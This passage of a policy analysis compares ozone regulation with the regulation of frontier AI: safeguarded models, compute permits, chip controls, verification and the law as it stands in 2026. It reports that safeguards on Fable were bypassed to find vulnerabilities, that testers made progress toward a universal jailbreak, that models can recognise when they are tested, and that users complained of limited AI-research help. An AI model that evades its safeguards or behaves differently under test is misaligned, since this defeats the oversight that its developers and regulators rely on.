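The nearest thing to a substitute that people can buy is a powerful model with some of its abilities blocked. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is available to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced new versions in November, split in the same way. The two versions cost the same, so customers do not pay extra for the safeguards.

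Smaller AI systems called classifiers check what users ask Fable and what it produces. When a classifier detects a request about hacking or dangerous biology, a weaker Claude model answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. The classifiers also look for distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on Fable's answers.

This barely affects most users. At the June launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch, and that Fable otherwise performed about as well as Mythos. But it affects some professions heavily. Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology questions. In August it cut switches on biology questions by about 85%, but Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

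Anthropic has also restricted help with building AI. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, reports complaints from people who use Claude for machine learning research. A company spokesperson replied that Anthropic does not degrade such answers when the model is in use, but had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training.

The safeguards have held up fairly well against misuse. In more than 1,000 hours of testing before the launch, outside researchers found no universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent them all.

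These safeguards do much less to prevent loss of control. Anthropic expects Fable to misbehave about as often as Mythos, because they are the same model underneath. The unrestricted version also still exists, and someone could steal it. Fable is more like a refrigerator with better seals, which still contains CFCs, than one that uses a substitute gas.

| Candidate | Benefit kept | Danger reduced | Main cost |
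|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems | High in some fields, low elsewhere | Mostly loss of control | No general-purpose help |
| Non-agentic systems | Advice and prediction | Loss of control, if nobody adds the ability to act | Most automated work |
| Safeguarded general models | Nearly all, for most users | Mostly misuse | Blocked work in biology and security |

### Could regulation produce better substitutes?

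Dugoua found that patents on CFC substitutes rose sharply after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. There are only small pieces of comparable evidence for AI. The clearest comes from June 2026, when Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government responded on 12 June by restricting foreigners' access to Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

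The government had lifted the restrictions by 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. A government can therefore get a better safeguard within weeks when a company's sales depend on it. But Anthropic had already doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the launch, and it improved the biology classifier without a government order. Commercial pressure to win back frustrated users may have been enough to prompt that improvement.

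None of this shows that regulation would produce a fundamentally safer kind of AI. Companies improve whatever the rules reward. A rule requiring tests of whether a model would help with a cyberattack would encourage better classifiers, and a limit on training would encourage smaller or more efficient models. To encourage systems that cannot escape human control, regulators would need a test for that property, which is hard to design because models can recognise when they are being tested.

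The June episode also showed how little one company can do alone. When Anthropic checked the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, it found several weaker models could identify them too, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic had a reason to play down the incident, but if its finding is right, blocking this behaviour in Fable doesn't protect anyone from an attacker who uses Kimi. Kimi is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it without the developer's safeguards.

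### A small industry with more to lose

A few companies dominate frontier AI, just as a few dominated CFC production, which makes it easier for governments to reach the key decision-makers. In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues wrote that a handful of US companies led the field, and cited an estimate that probably about 30 organisations worldwide could assemble enough chips to train a leading model.

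Otherwise the two industries look very different:

| | CFCs in the 1980s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading producers | Five companies in four countries | A few American companies, with Chinese developers behind them |
| Product | Mature bulk chemicals | Models that developers replace within months |
| Importance to the company | About 2% of DuPont's revenue | Anthropic's core business |
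| Supply after a ban | Runs out as equipment leaks | Downloaded models keep working |

DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a very large chemical company, but Anthropic has no comparable business to fall back on. It listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), and its share price has swung widely since. Investors who paid such prices expect growth, whereas CFC producers had seen flat prices for more than ten years.

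The listing also gives the people who make safety decisions more to lose. Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds shares worth more than $20 billion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's mission, can appoint four of the seven directors. But the founders can dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard legal scholar, told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to win a dispute over whether to delay a risky model.

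### What AI companies have supported and opposed

AI companies disagree about regulation, as CFC producers did. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. It argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

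Anthropic then supported weaker laws that mainly require developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company backed SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. He says the risks in 2023 and 2024 were still too unclear for more specific rules, which might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers.

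Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, and Meta refused. Political spending was also split. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours stronger safeguards.

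By mid-2026 Amodei wanted binding rules modelled on those for aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for developers to improve their models more slowly. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within hours.

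That is broader public support from competitors than DuPont had in 1986, when European producers were still resisting. But endorsing a slowdown is easy before anyone has set a limit. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had already taken voluntarily.

### The pause commitments and the statement against Anthropic

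Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of published safety rules, had included commitments to pause unilaterally if the company's precautions fell behind its models. Anthropic dropped those commitments in February 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit critical of the company. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the nonprofit's charges.

On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, the center published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, of weakening its safety pledges and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The center also alleges that the company presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and lobbied to weaken safety bills. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026)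 reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The signatories include the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Thomas Dietterich and the economist Oliver Hart.

Some of the signatories lead campaigns to pause AI, while others, such as Guillaume Verdon, want companies to build it as fast as possible. Their agreement shows wide distrust of Anthropic, but not which rules they would accept.

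An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety, and that it remained true to its vision. This reply addresses the general accusation of hypocrisy but not the complaints about the pause commitments or lobbying. At the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's models were safe and under human control, whatever the business or political pressure.

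This promise has the same weakness as DuPont's pledge of 1975, because the company itself decides when the evidence is enough. The Ozone Trends Panel's findings eventually led DuPont to act, but AI has no panel with a comparable measurement that would make the company decide.

### Who would gain from rules that bind everyone?

A developer that adds safeguards on its own may lose customers to one that does not. Suppose safeguards cost a company $50 million a year in sales, $10 million from work its model can no longer do and $40 million from customers who switch to a less careful rival. If a law bound both companies, the first could recover most of the $40 million, but much less if customers could switch to an open-weight model beyond the law's reach.

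This gives Anthropic a plausible commercial reason for asking in June for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. It also helps explain why a company might drop a promise to pause alone and still support a law that could make everyone pause. Altman told a conference in November that the race between developers was bad and that more caution was needed. Grey and Segerie argue that this kind of competitive pressure can push companies to release systems before testing them properly.

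DuPont also had reason to support limits because it expected to earn higher margins on the substitutes. There is little sign so far that substitutes in AI would earn higher margins, since Fable costs the same as Mythos. A company with a good testing team and strong classifiers would still meet new requirements more easily than its rivals. It might also profit from a slowdown if that preserved its lead.

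Critics see this as the real purpose of Amodei's proposals. Trent writes that the word "frontier" sounds like statesmanship but "functions like a moat". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change companies' behaviour. He objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly when the proposal comes from the company currently winning the race.

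Fixed costs could also keep newcomers out. If the required tests cost $5 million per model, a company with $10 billion in sales would spend 0.05% of its revenue to test one model, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. Amodei's compute threshold would exempt small developers, but not one trying to catch up with the leaders. He also asks for protection against political favouritism in decisions to block a model, but this would help only if the regulator were also independent of the companies.

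But whether regulation entrenches the leading developers depends on the rule. MAGIC would take frontier development away from Anthropic and its rivals. A ban on self-improving AI, which more than 100 protesters demanded outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing, would also remove something the company is accused of selling to investors. Amodei's plan would test automated AI research for danger instead of banning it. In 1986 DuPont likewise supported a limit on emissions but opposed the deep cuts that EPA officials wanted. A company's support for regulation is therefore better evidence of its view of the rule it proposes than of its view of stricter ones.

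DuPont's self-interest did not make the Montreal Protocol less effective at protecting the ozone layer, and a rule that profits Anthropic could still reduce the risks from AI. But entrenching the leading companies matters more in AI than it did with CFCs, because Grey and Segerie count concentrated power among the dangers of AI. A windfall tax like the one on CFCs would recover money from AI companies, but the same companies would still control the most capable models.

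## Could permits, trade restrictions and monitoring work for frontier AI?

Governments could cap the computing power that companies use to train frontier AI and let them trade permits under the cap, but the cap would loosen every year unless regulators kept lowering it. Trade restrictions look more promising because only a few companies make the chips that developers need. Both approaches depend on monitoring tools that engineers have only partly built.

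### Permits for training compute

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article by Christoph, proposes a market much like the one for sulfur dioxide. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total compute for those runs in each period, and require developers to hold permits. Christoph prefers to regulate compute rather than capabilities because cloud companies already record and bill compute by the hour, whereas people have to judge what a model can do.

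| | Title IV | Christoph's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One ton of sulfur dioxide | A unit of compute, adjusted for risk |
| Cap | 8.95 million tons a year from 2000 | Total compute for high-stakes runs, no figure given |
| Monitoring | Continuous, in the smokestack | Random audits |
| Penalty | $2,000 a ton, and an equal cut the next year | Escalating, no amounts given |
| Allocation | Mostly free | Auctions |

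Random audits need much larger penalties than continuous monitoring does. If a developer saves $50 million by training without permits and auditors catch one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed $500 million to make cheating unprofitable. Auctioning permits would raise money, which Christoph would spend partly on auditors and testing in poorer countries. But regulators could not then use free allowances to help settle disputes, as Congress did in 1990.

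The adjustment for risk has no counterpart in Title IV. Suppose two developers each plan a run of 10 units. One has strong safeguards and receives a multiplier of 0.5, so it needs 5 permits. The other has weak safeguards and receives a multiplier of 2, so it needs 20. This rewards safety, but it brings back the subjective judgements that Christoph wanted to avoid. It can also loosen the cap, since 100 permits would cover 200 units of compute if every developer received a multiplier of 0.5. Another problem is that a developer needs its permits before training, but, as Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, people often learn what a model can do only afterwards.

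AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a larger scheme in a scenario that its writers call a recommendation, not a prediction. In its "Plan A", the United States and China lead an effort to delay superintelligence until 2040. Countries limit growth in their production of AI chips and robots to fourfold a year and auction tradable permits. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares this to a tax on capital that funds a basic income, because governments would share the revenue among their citizens. Companies would find it harder to evade than an ordinary tax because they would have to pay before building anything.

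The review *Plan A by AI 2040* expects the robot limits to be the hardest part to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to a limit based on what each country already has. Congress settled its dispute over sulfur allowances by bargaining and a majority vote, but China and the United States would both have to agree to any limit.

### What a fixed cap allows as methods improve

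A ton of sulfur dioxide from the same smokestack does similar harm each year. A unit of training compute produces a more capable model each year, because developers find better algorithms and better data. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, one unit of compute will achieve as much after three years as 27 units (3 × 3 × 3) do now. A fixed cap on compute would then allow 27 times as much effective compute. To keep effective compute constant, the regulator would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year.

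Threefold a year is near the low end of current estimates of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly threefold to fourfold a year, and Bengio and colleagues give a range of two to six. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the rate at 2.1, lower than an earlier estimate of 2.83 for the same period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of about six. Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) and gave a best guess of ten, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. The highest of these estimates, about 60, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

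| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Effective compute under a fixed cap after three years |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1 times | 9 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 216 times |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| MIRI | 60 times | 216,000 times |

The uncertainty is as much of a problem as the speed. If a regulator tightened the cap assuming a threefold annual rate and the true rate was tenfold, effective compute would still grow 37-fold in three years.

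But a cap might slow these gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of them to methods that help more in larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates the idea with a method that doubles efficiency in a tiny run but multiplies it a thousandfold in a huge one. If a cap kept runs from growing, developers would miss the later gains from such methods. However, the first paper's experiments used small models, and the researchers extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger. Ho also notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason.

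Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. Permits for large training runs would do little to stop this once the larger model existed.

Saving permits for later worked well for sulfur but would make the problem worse for compute. If efficiency triples each year, a permit saved for two years would allow nine times as much effective compute as when the regulator issued it, so compute permits would need to expire. Efficiency is a clearer benefit when the aim is to save energy. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a market that rewards efficiency to improve access and sustainability, not to prevent a catastrophe.

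### Why trading suits some harms better than others

Permit trading works best when the total matters more than who causes it. If one plant emits a thousand tons less and a similar plant nearby emits a thousand more, about the same amount of acid falls. But ten small training runs may be much less dangerous than one run that uses as much compute as all ten combined.

Suppose a regulator gives ten developers 10 compute permits each. One developer buys half of everyone else's permits and now holds 55. The total is still 100, but the largest possible model can use 5.5 times as much compute as before. If the main danger comes from the most capable model, trading has increased it.

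A limit on each training run would help, as local pollution limits did under Title IV. But in AI, this limit would provide most of the protection against a catastrophe, and trading would only determine which companies could train models below it. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* simply bans AI systems above a set amount of compute.

Penalties for sulfur emissions would be similarly hard to carry over to AI. A utility that emitted too much sulfur could make up for it the next year, but a developer that lost control of a model, or let criminals steal it, might have no way to undo the damage.

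Compute can be useful to regulators even without a permit market. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using training compute to decide which models need closer scrutiny. Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations as a common threshold and expects governments to raise it over time so that it covers only the few leading systems. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, matching a model trained at that threshold today would take only about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in three years. A rising threshold would keep the rules focused on the newest models while letting others reproduce today's dangerous abilities unregulated.

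### Chips and access to markets

Belfield proposes using the supply of chips to bring countries into an agreement. Each country would first regulate its own developers, requiring them to report large training runs and submit to independent tests. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would check whether those national rules met a common standard. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to countries that failed the check.

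The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions threatened countries that did not join mainly with the loss of export markets, whereas the chip agreement would deny them chips they need. The threat would remain strong for years because developers have to keep buying new chips to compete. A country cannot stockpile a decade's supply of chips as it might with a refrigerant.

Some steps in chip production are more concentrated than CFC production, which five companies dominated. Belfield writes that only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, and that these companies are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He thinks a basic registry could begin with reports from six companies. It would also be harder for a new country to start making chips than CFCs, which were old chemicals that many countries could make. The chip supply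 chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build.

The plan is weakest with China. Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin with American allies and leave China out. Export controls already deny China the best chips, so threatening to withhold them would add little pressure. Offering to lift the controls might do more, as money did when China joined the Montreal Protocol.

In 2024 Belfield judged that export controls had mostly succeeded in limiting China's access to advanced chips. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mainly by Chinese institutions, argues that such controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and may harm the countries that impose them. Both claims could be true, because a country may struggle to buy chips and still obtain models by training efficiently or downloading them. Belfield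 accepts that his plans would be much less convincing if better algorithms greatly reduced the need for compute.

Market access could be a second source of pressure. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) mentions proposals for an international body to certify national regulators. Certified countries could refuse AI services from companies in uncertified countries. If a developer in an uncertified country earned $7 billion of its $10 billion in sales from certified countries, its government would have a strong reason to seek certification.

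An import ban would be hard to extend to goods designed with AI, because customs officers might not be able to tell them from other goods. The same problem arose under the Montreal Protocol with circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. Import rules would also do little to restrict open-weight models.

### Could a country detect secret training?

*Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. An inspector might need to confirm how much compute a company used, what safety tests it ran or how it uses the finished model. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre distinguishes checking a company's declared compute from checking that it has no undeclared runs. The second is harder because an inspector has to search for something that may not exist.

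Belfield suggests starting with a serial number for every advanced chip and a register of its owners. Random checks could then catch large diversions of registered chips, but could not find chips that nobody registered. Suppose a company secretly moves 10,000 of the million chips on the register. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random from the register and ask to see them, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

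A chip could also help prove where it is. An inspector would send it a coded message and time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be no more than 300 kilometres away. Other designs would stop a chip from working without regular approval, or prevent users from linking thousands of chips together. Chipmakers would have to build these features into new generations of chips.

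Much of this equipment does not yet exist in a form that rival governments would trust. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends prizes for new verification tools, hardware for testing them and a data centre built to be fully verifiable.

Without inspections, countries can break security agreements in secret. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in breach of a treaty that had no formal inspections. Defectors later exposed the programme. Inspectors can also miss violations, as in Iran, where an opposition group revealed hidden nuclear work in 2002 and the IAEA confirmed violations afterwards. Countries may also reject inspections to protect secrets. The United States opposed a verification plan for biological weapons partly to protect commercial information. AI companies would have similar objections, since an inspector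 who saw too much could learn how to copy a model.

The ozone treaty had an unusual advantage because CFCs escape into the air, where foreign scientists can measure them. A data centre large enough for frontier training also leaves signs, such as heavy electricity use. But as methods improve, a secret project needs fewer chips and less power, which makes it easier to hide.

### How long could an agreement last?

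*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to study a pause agreed by two rival countries. Each gains from the pause because it lowers the risk of catastrophe, but each is tempted to advance in secret. The agreement can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

In the main example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so this catch-up time would shrink, reaching 5.7 months after 24 months. Gan calculates that monitoring becomes too expensive once the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

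| Change to the example | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do matching, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot begin |

Plan A calls for a five-year pause, far longer than any result in the table. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, or quadruples every year, which is the same growth rate Plan A would allow in chip production. Slower growth in compute would give inspectors more time.

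The exact months are illustrative, since Gan took several figures from the AI Futures Project's work and assumed others. Still, the example shows why AI inspectors would have to detect cheating quickly. Illegal CFC-11 emissions continued for about five years before scientists published evidence of them, yet the ozone layer could still recover. In Gan's example, a cheating country could overtake its rival in well under a year.

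### A framework treaty first, then binding limits

Governments could follow the two steps that worked for ozone. A framework treaty might first commit them to report large training runs and develop common methods of inspection, and a later protocol could add limits. The most useful feature to copy would be the power the Montreal Protocol gives its members to tighten existing limits by vote. Members of an AI treaty would need to use that power often just to keep a compute limit from weakening.

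Even the ozone process might be too slow. A little over four years passed between the signing of the Vienna Convention and the first freeze on CFCs. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall more than a hundredfold in that time. Other treaties took longer. Governments spent three years negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, which took another eight to enter into force (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*).

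Negotiations usually take longer with more members. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In a later round, 125 countries took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues also warn that governments tend to weaken a treaty to attract members, as they did with the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join.

An AI agreement could begin with the few countries that can train frontier models and add others later. That would suit a limit on training, but it would leave most countries without a say. The World Internet Conference instead proposes a system centred on the United Nations. This would represent more countries, but they would probably take longer to agree on strict rules.

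### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest binding law, the AI Act. An amendment in force since July postponed its duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties concern sensitive uses, such as hiring, more than the training of frontier models. The Act places separate binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that these developers can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, and that the European Commission's guidelines do not bind courts or companies. The guidelines still matter because the Commission plans to base its enforcement on them.

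Britain has proposed international principles but has no dedicated law on frontier AI. The prime minister's office says Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham has indicated that an international agreement should come before a British bill, Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

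China already regulates generative AI services and requires labels on AI-generated content. In November its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of a system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites or apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The list is still a draft, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must already register sales of the listed technologies in advance.

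A US executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system for companies to show the government their most advanced models before release, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order explicitly rules out licences or advance approval. The government can still impose binding limits when it sees a security threat, as it did with Anthropic's models ten days after the order.

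State disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 place firmer duties on developers, but a bipartisan draft bill would, if passed, override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that members of Congress have become more willing to regulate AI. But in late September, the only AI measure Congress seemed likely to pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs (News From The States, *‘Dumbfounds us all’*, 2026).

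| | Binding now | Voluntary, proposed or postponed |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | Code of practice, high-risk duties |
| Britain | No dedicated law on frontier AI | Manchester Compact |
| China | Rules on AI services and labels, registration of listed exports | Broader AI law, final export controls |
| United States | State disclosure laws | Early government access to models, federal bill |

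None of these measures caps training compute, creates a market in permits, or gives one country the right to inspect another's data centres. American policy has also moved away from the first step in Belfield's plan. When he wrote in 2024, an executive order required developers to report the largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under that plan, an international agency could not certify the United States until Congress or a later president restored a reporting requirement.
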